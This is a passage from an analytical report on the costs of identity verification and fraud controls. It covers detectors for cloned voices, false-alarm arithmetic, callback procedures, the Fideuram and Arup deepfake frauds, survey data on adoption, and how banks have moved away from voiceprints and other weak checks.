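Staff costs don't shrink in the same way. If the automated fee in the example above fell from $3 to nothing, the average would only fall from $3.90 to 90 cents, because 15% of applicants would still need a $6 review. Only a lower failure rate or quicker staff could reduce it further. The failures often come from equipment that the organisation doesn't control. Biometric Update's *Login.gov to accept passports soon, mDLs by next March* reports that Login.gov's head of engineering, Luigi Ray-Montañez, blamed phone cameras that struggle with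 the barcode on the back of a driving licence.

A digital driving licence on the phone would avoid the photograph. In 2025 Login.gov planned to accept such licences by March 2026, but its August 2026 roadmap still lists them as future work. A forecast that relies on reusable credentials to cut costs should allow for delays like this.

The cost of account recovery per user also stays the same as the number of users grows. If 2% of passkey users lose every device that holds their key each year, and each needs 15 minutes of staff time to get back in, recovery costs $9 a case, or 18 cents a year averaged across all users. Recovery is also a tempting target for impostors, who may call the help desk and claim to have lost a key they can't copy. An organisation that saves money on recovery by asking easy questions loses much of the security it paid for.

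Some people can't use the cheap route at all. Over four years, the Department of Veterans Affairs spent $46.3 million more on the commercial service ID.me than on Login.gov, and the Social Security Administration spent $10.9 million more. GAO attributes this to the agencies' need to check people living abroad, since Login.gov required a US address. People without a suitable phone or document also need another route, such as Login.gov's option of taking a barcode and an identity card to a post office. As easy cases move to software, the cases left to staff will tend to be harder and slower, so *h* may well rise.

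Attackers also push costs up. Cruz Cain (2026), in *Identity Verification*, told a House subcommittee that fraudulent accounts had passed Login.gov's identity proofing and that its anti-fraud team wanted another layer of verification. That layer would cost money even if the number of customers stayed the same.

### Fitting a cost curve

The simplest cost curve is the earlier formula for total spending, *vn* + *F*, where *n* is the number of checks, *v* the cost of each additional one and *F* the fixed cost. To fit it, a forecaster collects yearly bills and completed-check counts from several buyers of the same service, plots bills against counts, and draws the straight line closest to the points. Suppose three agencies paid $70,000 for 5,000 checks, $130,000 for 20,000 and $250,000 for 50,000. The fitted line gives a *v* of $4 and an *F* of $50,000, so the predicted bill for 100,000 checks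 is $450,000, or $4.50 each.

Costs also fall over time as suppliers gain experience. Forecasters often assume that every doubling of the cumulative number of units lowers the unit cost by the same percentage:

unit cost = *A* × *Q*^(−*b*)

where *Q* is the number of checks made so far, and *A* and *b* come from the data. On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line with slope −*b*, and each doubling lowers the cost by 1 − 2^(−*b*). A slope of −0.32, for example, means a fall of about 20% per doubling.

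Fitting such curves to price lists can mislead, although the lists are easy to find. For example, GAO gives three of Login.gov's tariffs for signing in, and each implies a different relation between price and volume. The first two rows assume an agency that fills its price band.

| Tariff | Price per user, smallest band | Price per user, largest band | Change per doubling of users |
|---|---|---|---|
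| Before fiscal year 2021, per year | 30 cents | 11 cents | −11% |
| Fiscal years 2021–24, enterprise plan, per month | 4 cents | 21 cents | +29% |
| From July 2024, per month | 10 cents | 8.6 cents | −2% |

The cost of running the servers can't have followed all three patterns. GSA changed how it divided the bill among its customers, so a curve fitted to any one of these lists would reflect that decision rather than the cost of the servers.

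Subsidies also distort prices. Login.gov is supposed to recover its costs from agencies, but Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to pilot face matching technology this summer for Login* (2024) reports that GSA was covering some identity-proofing costs from a $187 million modernisation grant. The fee was therefore lower than the cost of the check.

The check itself can also change while its price does. Under the tariff that began in fiscal year 2021, Login.gov charged $5 for an active verified user, but it did not yet compare a selfie with the document. It won certification for that comparison in October 2024, after the price had fallen to $3. A forecaster who treated the $5 and $3 checks as the same would underestimate the improvement. According to Nextgov/FCW, GSA's inspector general found in 2023 that officials had misled agencies by claiming that the service met a NIST standard when it didn't.

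Even the size of the price cut is uncertain. GSA said agencies could save as much as 70% on proofing. GAO does not say whether the old $5 charge was yearly. If it was, a user active for five years would have cost an agency $25 under the old pricing and $7 under the new, a saving of 72%, which is close to GSA's figure. For a user active for only one year, the saving would have been 40%.

Spending per user is also an unreliable comparison when the mix of services differs. From 2020 to 2023, agencies paid $209.1 million for commercial services with about 60 million users, or roughly $3.50 per user, and $32.5 million for Login.gov with about 190 million users, or roughly 17 cents per user. But most of the commercial spending was on proofing and most of the Login.gov spending was on sign-ins, so the twentyfold gap mostly reflects the difference between those services. Seven agencies told GAO that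 commercial services were more cost-effective.

A better curve would plot what buyers paid per person who passed the check, with a new curve begun whenever the check changed. Few buyers publish enough data for this, so for now a forecaster should put a wide range around any slope.

### How automated detectors work

Automated detectors look for traces that speech software leaves in the sound. *SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for live calls. It splits the sound into short frames and measures the energy at each frequency, how that energy changes over time, and how much faint noise is present. The noise is useful evidence because synthetic speech can have less of it than a real microphone always adds. A classifier trained on real and fake recordings turns these measurements into a score. Depending on the score, the system logs the call, requires a further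 check or ends the call.

Computing speed rarely limits these checks. SENTRY's prototype decides in 220 billionths of a second once it has its measurements, though the caller must first speak for long enough to supply them. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces results from a public leaderboard run by the company Podonos, which lists timings for other detectors on clips averaging 4.8 seconds. Of the 17 commercial systems with timings, 13 took less than 0.6 seconds a clip. One took 5.7 seconds, so it would fall behind a live conversation. Most of the timings come from the vendors' own tests.

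The accuracy of a check for cloned voices depends on the phone line. Older phone connections discard frequencies above about 4,000 Hz, where many traces of cloning lie. SENTRY had an equal error rate of 1.25% on high-quality audio, meaning that at one setting it missed 1.25% of fakes and wrongly flagged the same share of real clips. The rate was 5.05% over a simulated phone line, but the two tests used different recordings, so the line may not account for the whole difference.

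Speech from unfamiliar software is harder to detect, because a classifier learns the quirks of the generators in its training data and a new generator may have different ones. SENTRY's tests used only generators that had also appeared in its training, so neither error rate shows how well it would detect speech from a new one. To address this, Banerjee and colleagues included a second component, trained only on real speech so that it would flag anything unusual. On its own, this component had equal error rates of 30% and 43%, compared with 50% for guessing.

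The detector that Müller and Choong ran beside their listening game was right 94.5% of the time overall. Its accuracy was above 99% on four of the ten families of speech software, but only about 84% on speech models built like language models and 85% on diffusion models, which build up sound by removing noise step by step. Old detectors do far worse. On the Podonos leaderboard, nine of the 11 detectors with downloadable software scored between 48% and 63% on a test where half the clips were fake. One of them labeled every clip fake. Selvarajan and colleagues blame the low scores on training data made with speech systems from 2018 or earlier.

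The best commercial results look much better. The lowest error rate on the leaderboard fell from 1.95% in May 2026 to 0.07% in October, when two versions of one product each made three mistakes in 4,524 clips. Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, which sells that product.

Error rates would probably be higher in a call centre. The clips of real speech came from three well-known public collections, which a vendor could have used in training. Most vendors ran the test themselves and sent in their answers. Under the October rules, a vendor sees its score before deciding whether to publish it, which favours good results. Podonos has made phone-quality versions of the clips, but its October release had no results for them. Even on the clean clips, other commercial products wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 53.7% of real speech.

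### The false-alarm calculation

Suppose one call in 10,000 is fake, and a detector wrongly flags 5.5% of genuine calls and misses 5.5% of fakes. These error rates follow from Müller and Choong's 94.5% accuracy, assuming the two rates are equal. Among 10,000 calls, the detector would wrongly flag about 550 of the 9,999 genuine ones and have a 94.5% chance of catching the fake. That is about 582 false alarms for each fake caught (550 / 0.945).

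In general, with *p* as the share of fake calls, *f* the false-alarm rate and *d* the share of fakes caught,

false alarms per fake caught = (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pd*)

A lower false-alarm rate reduces the ratio proportionally. For detectors at the top of the leaderboard, which have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and miss almost nothing, the ratio is about ten to one. At SENTRY's error rate on a simulated phone line, it would be about 530 to one.

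Whether 582 false alarms are too many depends on what the company does about them. If it cut off every flagged caller, it would turn away one in 18 genuine customers to stop a handful of fake callers. If it let staff use their judgment, they would soon learn that alarms are nearly always wrong and start ignoring them.

A fixed rule of calling back after every alarm works much better. Calling everyone back at $6 each costs about $67,000 per fraud stopped, as in the earlier callback example. Calling back only the 551 flagged callers costs about $3,300 and stops 0.85 of a fraud, or about $3,900 per fraud stopped. A detector fee of 5 cents a call would raise that to about $4,500. Even a mediocre detector could therefore make checks worthwhile when much smaller sums are at stake.

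The saving depends on how many impostors use synthetic speech. If half of them used their own voices, the detector would miss nearly all of that half, and the cost per fraud stopped would roughly double. For very large payments, the company should still call back every time, because missing an extra 5.5% of frauds costs more than it saves by making fewer callbacks.

### Honest callers with synthetic voices

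A detector tests whether speech is synthetic, not whether the account holder authorised the request. A genuine customer tricked by a fraudster into making a payment passes the test, while customers who speak through a clone of their own voice or have an AI agent ring the bank fail it.

This limits what better detectors can achieve. If 1% of honest callers used an AI agent or a speech aid, and one call in 10,000 was a fraud with a cloned voice, a detector that recognized every synthetic voice without error would flag about 100 honest callers for every fraudster. If 10% did, it would flag about 1,000, which is worse than the flawed detector in the earlier example. The bank would still have to find out who was behind each of those calls.

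A bank that expects many such calls needs some proof of authority that doesn't depend on the voice, such as a passkey the customer uses to approve the agent's request. Approval would take the customer a few seconds, and the bank would no longer need to know whether the voice was synthetic. It would also spare people with speech aids from explaining their disability on every call. Until then, the bank should count these callers in its false-alarm rate, because they face the same delay as anyone else the software flags.

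### Replacing the signatures behind credentials

Passkeys and digital driving licences rely on digital signatures, which prove that a particular device or issuer holds a secret key. Anyone with a large enough quantum computer could forge most of the signatures now in use, so organisations already had to plan to replace them.

Events in late 2026 made the timing less certain. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in December that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch, although they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The replacement is also uncertain. The security of ML-DSA, one of the new US signature standards, depends on certain lattice problems being hard to solve, and on 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some problems of this type. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers,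 found that the attack does not break ML-DSA but expected the attack to improve. The panel still advised organisations to keep switching, so some may have to replace their signatures twice.

The cost of switching from the old signatures depends mostly on whether the switch comes before or after someone can forge them. Suppose a service with 10 million verified users spends $2 million on engineering and testing (both figures are invented). If no one can forge the old signatures yet, each user signs in as usual and the device creates a new key in the background, so the switch costs 20 cents a user.

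If criminals can already forge the old signatures, an impostor could sign in and register a new key just as easily, so the service would have to verify its users' identities again. At the $3.90 per applicant worked out above, that adds $39 million. About 1.5 million people would fail the automated check, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 140 staff. Few organisations could hire and train that many people quickly, so many customers would probably lose access for weeks.

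Physical credentials are harder to replace because some cards and security keys can't accept new software. If each of the 10 million users needed a new card at an assumed $10 including postage, the cards alone would cost $100 million. Switching cards as they come up for renewal would avoid most of this cost, since the issuer would have replaced them anyway.

A forecaster can include the risk of having to repeat proofing by multiplying the extra cost by its probability. Even a 5% chance adds about $2 million to the expected bill, as much as the engineering work. A service that can switch early therefore has good reason to do so, and to build software that can change signatures again without starting over.

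## Confirming a request through a second channel

The callback in the earlier examples cost $6 and stopped 90% of frauds, but that rate depends on how carefully people follow the procedure. A clerk who calls the wrong number or asks the wrong question still spends ten minutes on the check but doesn't stop the fraud.

### How to make a callback

Suppose the clerk in the accounts department has just heard the chief executive's voice ask for a large payment. Out-of-band verification then takes five steps:

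1. End the call, however urgent it seems.
2. Find a phone number or other channel in records that existed before the request.
3. Reach the person who supposedly made the request.
4. Go through the exact request, including the amount, the recipient and the account number.
5. Write down who confirmed it, when, and through which channel.

Ending the call gives the clerk time to think. Benda told the US Senate committee that a pause interrupts the criminal's script. Ending the call also lets the clerk place the next one. If the supposed chief executive rings back first, the clerk still doesn't know who is calling, even if the display shows the right number.

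A fraudster can corrupt the records used for callbacks by asking a company to update a supplier's phone number in March and its bank account in April. The April callback then reaches the fraudster. Calling the old number to confirm the new one prevents this. The Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report Key Highlights* (2026) found that 96% of organisations had policies for verifying changes to invoices, bank details and contact details.

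The clerk has to check each detail because part of a fraudulent request may be true. The Association for Financial Professionals' *2020 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Report* (2020) describes fraudsters who take over a supplier's real email account and redirect payments for real invoices. If the clerk asks only whether the supplier sent an invoice for $80,000, the supplier will truthfully say yes, even though the account number in the request is false. Asking the supplier to read out the account number is safer than reading it to them, since a busy person may agree without listening.

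When the clerk can't reach the right person, the payment has to wait or a deputy has to confirm it. The company should name the deputies in advance, because an impostor may suggest one.

### Why the requester must not control the second channel

A confirmation is useful only if a fraudulent request is less likely to get one than a genuine request is. Suppose 10% of urgent, confidential payment requests are fraudulent, and the confirmation is a call from a second person, arranged by the requester. Fraudsters can arrange such a call as easily as honest people can. If 95% of fraudulent requests and 95% of genuine ones are confirmed this way, a confirmed request still has a 10% chance of being fraudulent.

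Now suppose the clerk calls a number from the company directory instead. The real person confirms 95% of genuine requests, and fraudsters manage to intercept the call 2% of the time. The chance that a confirmed request is fraudulent becomes

(0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.95)

or about one in 430.

More channels don't help if the same people control them all. Benda describes frauds that move from a social media advertisement to text messages, a video call and a fake website, each appearing to confirm the others. A victim who has seen four consistent pieces of evidence may feel much surer than one who has seen a single message, but the request is no more likely to be genuine.

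### Five methods compared

The times below are assumptions, apart from the ten-minute callback carried over from the earlier examples.

| Method | What it stops | Time for each request | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback to a number on record | Cloned voices, swapped faces, false caller ID | 10 minutes of staff time, plus any wait | A criminal has taken over the number, or staff call a number from the message |
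| Confirmation in a bank's app | Someone phoning the bank in a customer's voice | Under a minute for the customer | The customer approves without reading, or on a fraudster's instructions |
| Two-person approval | Mistakes or dishonesty by one employee | 5 minutes for the second employee | Both people rely on the same false evidence |
| Family code word | A cloned relative's voice | A few seconds, after 10 minutes to agree it | People forget it, or panic and don't ask |
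| Meeting in person | All imitation by phone or video | An hour or more, plus travel | An accomplice attends with false documents |

A criminal can take over a phone number by persuading the phone company to move it to another SIM card. Voice cloning makes this more dangerous, because an impostor can now answer a callback in the executive's voice. Confirming by text is weaker still, because the criminal doesn't need to imitate a voice. In the 2026 survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, 36% of organisations reported fraudulent texts from a known number whose phone a criminal had compromised. This is probably 36% of the 28% that had received scam texts on company phones, or about 10% of all organisations that had experienced payments fraud. To confirm very large payments, a company can call a landline or a colleague in the same building as the executive.

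Confirmation in a bank's app works because the bank sends the request to a device the customer enrolled earlier. An impostor with a perfect clone of the customer's voice doesn't have that device. The method is much weaker when the fraudster is talking to the customer. Benda notes that criminals posing as a bank's fraud department ask customers to approve a login. A prompt that names the payee and the amount, rather than only asking for approval, gives the customer a chance to notice the fraud.

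Two-person approval helps if the second person looks at different evidence. Two approvers who each independently spot half of all frauds will together spot 75%, but if the second trusts the first, they spot only 50% and the company has still paid for two people's time. One organisation in the 2026 survey described how a scammer took over a key supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices, which passed every approval step because each approver saw an invoice from the supplier's real address.

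A family code word is an unusual kind of second channel because the relatives agreed on it earlier, usually face to face, in a conversation that an impostor on the phone has no access to. It is somewhat like the security questions that NIST rejects, but no company database holds the answer, so a leak can't expose it. The word protects only against someone claiming to be a relative. Benda describes emergency scams in which a second caller poses as a lawyer, police officer or doctor, whom the family wouldn't expect to know the word. The family therefore also needs a rule about hanging up and calling the relative directly.

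Urgency and deference can lead people to skip any of the five methods. Companies can reduce this pressure by not leaving the decision to the employee. The Association for Financial Professionals recommends setting clear policies on how long a standard payment takes and examining emergency payments closely. A rule against same-day payments to new accounts, for example, gives a clerk a reason to refuse an urgent request.

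### The Fideuram fraud, step by step

The fraudsters who targeted Fideuram in February 2026 controlled all three channels used in the fraud. *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (il Giornale, 2026), which draws on reporting by *Corriere della Sera*, describes the sequence of events.

Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, first received a WhatsApp message in the name of Carlo Messina, chief executive of the parent group, Intesa Sanpaolo. The message said that a foreign deal needed several urgent transfers and that, for technical reasons, they had to go through Fideuram's treasury. The claim about technical reasons explained in advance why the head of a much larger bank would need a subsidiary's help.

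The phone call that followed used a clone of the voice of Paolo Nastasi, who runs the Italian practice of the law firm A&O Shearman. The real Nastasi knew nothing about it. Emails that appeared to come from the firm then gave the names and account details of foreign companies. On the chairman's instruction, the finance director sent about €95 million, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

Molesini had, in a sense, heard from a second person through a second channel, but the fraudsters chose the lawyer, placed the call and supplied the voice. A fraudulent request was certain to get this confirmation, so it was no evidence that the request was genuine. The confirmation also needed to come from Messina, because even the real Nastasi could have confirmed only what he believed Messina wanted.

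Calling Messina on a number already in Fideuram's records, or calling the law firm's main switchboard and asking for Nastasi, could have exposed the fraud. A reply to the WhatsApp message would have gone to the fraudsters.

Reports differ on how much of the €95 million was recovered. Reuters' sources said that authorities had recovered roughly €53 million and that some €36 million was missing, which leaves €6 million unexplained. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) gives €59 million recovered, which is consistent with €36 million missing.

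Rounding is the most likely explanation. The recovered money consists of "more than" €40 million that a Chinese bank blocked and returned, and €13 million that Italian and Portuguese authorities froze in Portugal. Adding 40 and 13 gives Reuters' figure of €53 million. If the Chinese bank returned €46 million, the total would be €59 million.

Fideuram recovered this much because its internal controls detected the transfers quickly and it alerted other banks. The fraudsters had already converted the missing €36 million into cryptocurrency. A callback before payment avoids the need to detect the fraud and stop the money before it is moved out of reach.

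Milan prosecutors are investigating two more frauds against banks that involved cloned voices. In May 2026 a manager at one bank authorised about €24 million in payments, and a smaller bank lost about €2 million. Both recovered part of the money. The three investigations have no known connection, according to il Giornale. Experience with large payments evidently didn't protect these victims, perhaps because an urgent request for millions surprises a banker less than it would most people.

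### Arup, Moratti and a fraud that failed

The video call in the 2024 Arup fraud in Hong Kong was also a false confirmation. According to Il Post, which does not name Arup and mistakenly calls the victim a financial institution, the employee was suspicious of the first message, about a confidential transaction. The employee then received an invitation to the video conference, where a fabricated chief financial officer confirmed the request.

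The employee was right to be suspicious, but the false confirmation removed that suspicion. A second channel that the requester supplies can therefore be worse than none, because with only the message, the employee might have refused to pay or asked someone else.

The businessman Massimo Moratti, a former president of the football club Inter, lost nearly €1 million in 2025 to someone using a cloned voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto. Authorities later recovered almost all of the money. The caller had asked for it to free two hostages in the Middle East, but the hostages did not exist. The story discouraged checking because anyone who believed it would worry that talking about the hostages could endanger them.

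Fraudsters also use paperwork to keep victims quiet. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Governo* reports a warning from the Italian prime minister's office about fake WhatsApp accounts in the name of Alfredo Mantovano, a senior official. The impostors asked business owners to sign "confidentiality agreements". They sometimes wanted the handwritten signature of a company's head, which they later used to deceive its employees or customers. A signed letter used as a second channel may therefore also come from the fraudster.

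The Association for Financial Professionals' *2023 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Report* (2023) describes a simpler attempt that a callback stopped. A company received an email saying that one of its suppliers had changed banks. The team that sets up suppliers called the supplier to ask about the specific change, and the supplier said it had not changed banks. In the 2025 case described earlier, staff instead called the number in the fraudster's email, and only luck saved the money.

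The successful callback comes from one anonymous anecdote about an email, so it doesn't show how often callbacks work against cloned voices. But the supplier would have given the same answer if the request had come by phone in a familiar voice.

### Meeting new employees in person

An employer hiring remotely has no phone number for the applicant that predates the application. Everything in its records, including the references, came from the applicant. A callback therefore can't establish who the applicant is, so the employer needs identity proofing instead. Some employers have gone back to interviewing in person.

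The cost of meeting in person depends mostly on travel and on how many people the employer meets. Suppose the employer spends $400 to bring in the chosen candidate and $36 on an hour of staff time, or $436 in total. If one remote hire in 1,000 is an impostor and the meeting stops 90% of them, the meeting breaks even when an impostor would cause a loss of $436 / (0.001 × 0.9), or about $484,000. If the candidate lives near an office and has no travel expenses, the break-even loss is $40,000. Flying in five finalists instead of one would raise it to about $2.4 million.

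An employer concerned only about identity should therefore meet just the successful candidate in person, before giving them access to its systems, and interview the others by video. Employers that bring everyone in probably have other reasons too, such as stopping candidates from using AI to answer the questions, so a rise in in-person interviews would overstate the demand for identity checks. A forecaster's survey should ask employers why they interview in person.

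An in-person meeting may also fail to show who will do the work. An accomplice could attend, show documents and collect the laptop, then pass it to someone else who uses a live face swap to look like the accomplice on later video calls. Checking the documents against the person in the room helps against a stolen identity but not against this arrangement. Occasional later meetings in person would make it harder to sustain.

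### How quickly companies adopted callbacks

The surveys by the Association for Financial Professionals provide the longest record of adoption. They cover US treasury staff and are mainly about email fraud. The table compares the share of organisations using each practice.

| Practice | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training staff to recognise fraudulent emails | 80% | 96% |
| Policies for verifying changes to invoices and bank details | 70% | 96% |
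| Calling the payee on a number from official records | 65% | 94% |
| Forbidding payments based on email or similar messages alone | 61% | 91% |

The share of firms using callbacks rose by 29 percentage points in six years, just under five points a year. A linear forecast would exceed 100% in 2027, so it is better to work with odds, the number of firms that use callbacks for each firm that doesn't. The odds rose from 1.9 to 15.7, or about 43% a year.

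Some of that growth may come from changes in the questionnaire. The 2020 report gives the share of firms that had implemented each control, whereas the 2026 survey also asked firms to rate how well each control worked. Rating each control in a list may prompt respondents to claim more of them. If the newer format would have produced 80% in 2019 instead of 65%, the odds grew by only about 26% a year. Different firms also answered the two surveys.

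In the 2023 report, 53% of organisations said they validated payment details verbally, 17% relied on a bank or vendor, 16% used an outside service, and 9% did nothing. These answers and a small "other" category add up to 100%, so a firm that used several methods apparently had to choose one, and we can't conclude from the 53% that callbacks became less common after 2019.

Cloned voices probably had little to do with the rise. In the 2023 survey, 1% of organisations reported a deepfake attempt. The Association for Financial Professionals' *2024 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2024) also found 1%, and the next two surveys found 5% and 7%. Callbacks were already common in 2019, when companies were worried about email. The past growth rate therefore shows how fast firms can adopt a cheap check once they see a need. It doesn't measure their response to cloning. The surveys also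 don't count callbacks to an executive who seems to have asked for a payment.

Passcodes known to both parties in a transfer have more room to spread, since only 42% of organisations used them in 2025. If the odds of an organisation using them grew by 26% to 43% a year, the share would reach between 64% and 75% in 2029. Slower growth seems more likely, because a company can introduce callbacks on its own but needs the other party's agreement to use a passcode. Companies may also see less need for passcodes, which 52% of treasury staff rated very effective in the 2026 survey, compared with 63% for callbacks, the highest rating for any of the eight measures. These ratings are opinions, and a firm that has lost no money may credit a control that fraudsters haven't tested.

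### Having a policy and following it

The Association for Financial Professionals' *2025 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report Key Highlights* (2025) found that 66% of organisations with policies against email fraud had fully implemented them. The others were still testing or reviewing their policies, or had only written them down. Full implementation was less common among smaller firms (59%) than among those with revenue of at least $1 billion (72%).

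In 2025, 94% of firms had callback policies. If that figure includes firms at every stage of adopting them, and 66% of those firms had put them fully into practice, about 62% of all firms would have had working callbacks. This is a rough lower estimate, because the 66% covers all of a firm's policies on email fraud, and callbacks may be among the first that firms introduce.

Even a fully implemented policy depends on staff following it every time. One organisation reported in the 2025 survey that its accounts staff had skipped the required controls when changing a payee's bank details after a spoofed email. The company wired the money to fraudsters and got it back from China several weeks later.

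A manager who audits the callback log could easily miss it if staff skip callbacks more often on fraudulent requests. Suppose staff make 95% of the required callbacks, but only 60% when a fraudster claims to be their boss and insists on speed. Fraudulent requests are so rare that the overall rate in the log is still 95%. If each callback stops 90% of frauds, the manager would expect the policy to stop about 86% of them, but it stops 54%. With one fraudulent request in 10,000, the break-even loss is then about $106,000, compared with $67,000 if staff never skipped a callback.

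Companies can measure the 60% by staging fake calls from senior executives and counting how many employees pay without checking. In 2019, a quarter of organisations with a fraud policy didn't test it at all. In 2023, 49% said they had finished testing their policies against email fraud, but the two figures can't show a trend because they answer different questions.

There is less evidence on households. Benda recommends family passwords but gives no figure for how many families have one. Without a poll that asks about them directly, a reasonable guess is that 5% to 25% of families have one now. If the odds of having one grow by 26% to 43% a year, the rate estimated for callbacks, the share would reach 50% in about three to thirteen years.

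Banks already have a way to reach most of their customers. Benda cites a February 2026 poll of 4,456 US adults, commissioned by the American Bankers Association, in which three in five had received an alert about suspicious activity on their account. Of those, 96% found the alerts valuable. The poll didn't measure how many customers could use a bank's app to check whether a caller was from the bank. Benda says banks "increasingly" use out-of-band verification but gives no number, so a forecaster would have to count these features in the apps directly.

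## How banks change their checks, and how long it takes

A bank that adds a better check may not remove the old one. Even if customers can confirm a request in an app, an impostor can still get in if the bank's phone line accepts a voice or the answer to a security question as proof of identity. A forecast of when remote callers will need a separate check therefore depends on how long banks keep a method after someone shows how to defeat it.

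### How long earlier checks lasted

The table dates each stage for five checks. "Replaced" means that most transactions or organisations have stopped relying on the method. Some dates are approximate, because criminals were forging signatures and copying cards long before anyone staged a demonstration.

| Check | First public demonstration | First official warning | Rule change | Mostly replaced | Main driver |
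|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures on card purchases (UK) | No clear date | No clear date | January 2005: new liability rule | 2006 | Liability |
| Magnetic stripes (US) | Copied cards common by the 1990s | 2011: card networks announce the coming change | October 2015: new liability rule | About 2018 | Liability |
| Security questions | September 2008: break-in to the politician Sarah Palin's email | June 2011: US bank regulators | June 2017: NIST drops them | Not yet on phone lines | Personal data online |
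| Texted codes | 2010: phone malware that copied banks' codes | July 2016: NIST draft | June 2017: NIST restricts them | Not yet | Interception and trickery |
| Voiceprints | May 2017: a reporter's twin; February 2023: an AI clone | May 2023: letters from a US senator | July 2025: NIST bans them | Not yet | Voice cloning |

The data on a magnetic stripe never changes, so anyone who copies it can make a working card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, using a key that never leaves the chip. Before October 2015, the US bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit in a shop. From that month, the card networks put the loss on whichever side, bank or shop, had not adopted chips, which gave shops a reason to replace terminals that still worked.

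No comparable change has ended the use of texted codes. According to SecurityWeek's *NIST Denounces SMS 2FA*, the first move against them came in late July 2016, when NIST published a draft that proposed phasing them out. The final version, NIST's *Special Publication 800-63B* (2017), only restricted them, and they are still restricted. Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, an organisation that texts codes has to offer every user an alternative, and should check for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before sending a code.

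The best alternative, passkeys, also wasn't ready for years. Jeremy Grant, coordinator of the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, says in Help Net Security's *Financial groups lay out a plan to fight AI identity attacks* (2026) that passkeys began to reach consumers on a large scale only in late 2023. Security questions have lasted even longer. American Banker reported in 2025 that banks were pairing voiceprints with security questions, two methods that people already know how to defeat.

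Liability seems to make the biggest difference to how quickly checks change. In Britain, most card payments in shops had switched to the new method about a year after liability for fraud moved to whoever kept the old one. In the United States, this took about three years. Security questions and texted codes are still in use nine and a half years after NIST, whose guidelines banks don't have to follow, acted against them.

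An estimate of the delay is better if it counts the years of waiting for the three methods still in use as well as for those already replaced. Averaging only the finished cases would give about two years. There were two replacements in about four years of waiting with a liability change. If replacement is equally likely at any time, that rate gives a method about a 77% chance of being replaced within three years. Without a liability change, there were no replacements in about 20 years of waiting. Even a rate so high that there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no replacements in that time gives just a 36% chance of replacement within three years.

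This is a very small sample, and a single NIST document changed the rules for both security questions and texted codes. The 77% also overstates how quickly liability rules work, because US banks and shops had four years' notice before the change took effect. If a regulator announced a similar rule in 2027 with the same notice, it would take effect in 2031, after the forecast closes at the end of 2029.

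### How chips moved fraud online

UK Finance attributes a continuous fall in counterfeit card fraud since 2008 to chips. But a chip doesn't protect a purchase in which the customer types the card number into a website. In 2025, counterfeit cards cost £4.7 million, while remote purchase fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details online, by phone or by post, cost £423.5 million, 90 times as much.

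British remote purchase fraud roughly doubled between 2004 and 2008, as shops moved to chip cards. Online shopping was also growing quickly, so chips can't account for the whole increase. Counterfeiting continued for a while, because criminals used copied cards in countries whose terminals still read the magnetic stripe. UK Finance says they still do this.

Texted codes and other checks on online purchases then made each theft less profitable, and criminals responded by stealing from more people. The average loss in a remote purchase case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. Total losses hardly changed, but fraud fell relative to card spending. UK Finance says criminals often persuade victims to reveal the code, then use it to add the card to a digital wallet or make a single purchase.

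A forecaster can allow for this movement in the break-even formula. If a share *m* of the prevented losses reappears somewhere else at the same organisation's expense, then

adjusted break-even value = original break-even value / (1 − *m*)

If half the prevented losses returned through another route, the break-even value in the earlier callback example would rise from about $67,000 to $133,000. This could happen to a bank that replaced voiceprints with texted codes, since a criminal who can no longer imitate the customer may phone the customer and ask for the code.

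### Voiceprints after the 2023 demonstrations

Voiceprints were fallible before cloning became easy. In 2017 a BBC reporter's twin brother got past HSBC's voice check by imitating him. In 2023, according to American Banker, a *Vice* reporter used an AI clone to get past the voice check at Lloyds Bank in Britain, and a *Wall Street Journal* reporter did the same on Chase's credit card line in the United States.

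Both journalists were trying to get into their own accounts, so they could record as much of their own speech as they liked and already knew any personal details the bank might ask for. The demonstrations showed that the software could accept a clone, but not how often a thief would succeed.

Politicians quickly noticed the risk from voice cloning. In May 2023 Sherrod Brown, then chair of the US Senate Banking Committee, wrote to several large banks about it. NIST did not ban voice comparison until July 2025, in guidelines that took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 comments (NIST, 2025). The ban applies even when voice is combined with another factor. The Kantara Initiative's certification criteria followed almost a year later, according to Biometric Update.

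Biometric Update's *US financial regulators cite biometrics in urging stricter customer authentication* describes August 2021 guidance in which US bank regulators listed voice biometrics as an example of stronger call centre security. Criminals had been talking call centre staff into resetting passwords, and a voiceprint was better than an agent's judgment. A bank that still uses voiceprints can therefore cite its regulators' guidance, even though NIST forbids the method.

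Amazon's withdrawal from voice authentication is weaker evidence of a move away from the method than it first appears. Its Voice ID service, launched in 2021, identified callers for companies that ran their call centres on Amazon's software. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that Amazon stopped taking new customers on 20 May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support. But Amazon recommended another voice authentication company, Pindrop, and gave customers a way to transfer their stored voice data, so those who followed the recommendation would still use voice authentication. Simon Marchand, a biometrics consultant, blamed the closure on Amazon's lack of expertise and investment.

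Banks and credit unions have responded in different ways:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Adopting voiceprints | Metro Credit Union in Massachusetts announced a voice system in 2025 that would let members reach their accounts with just their voice. Piedmont Advantage Credit Union announced one for 2026. |
| Offering them to customers | AIB, the Irish bank, describes its voiceprint service on its website. |
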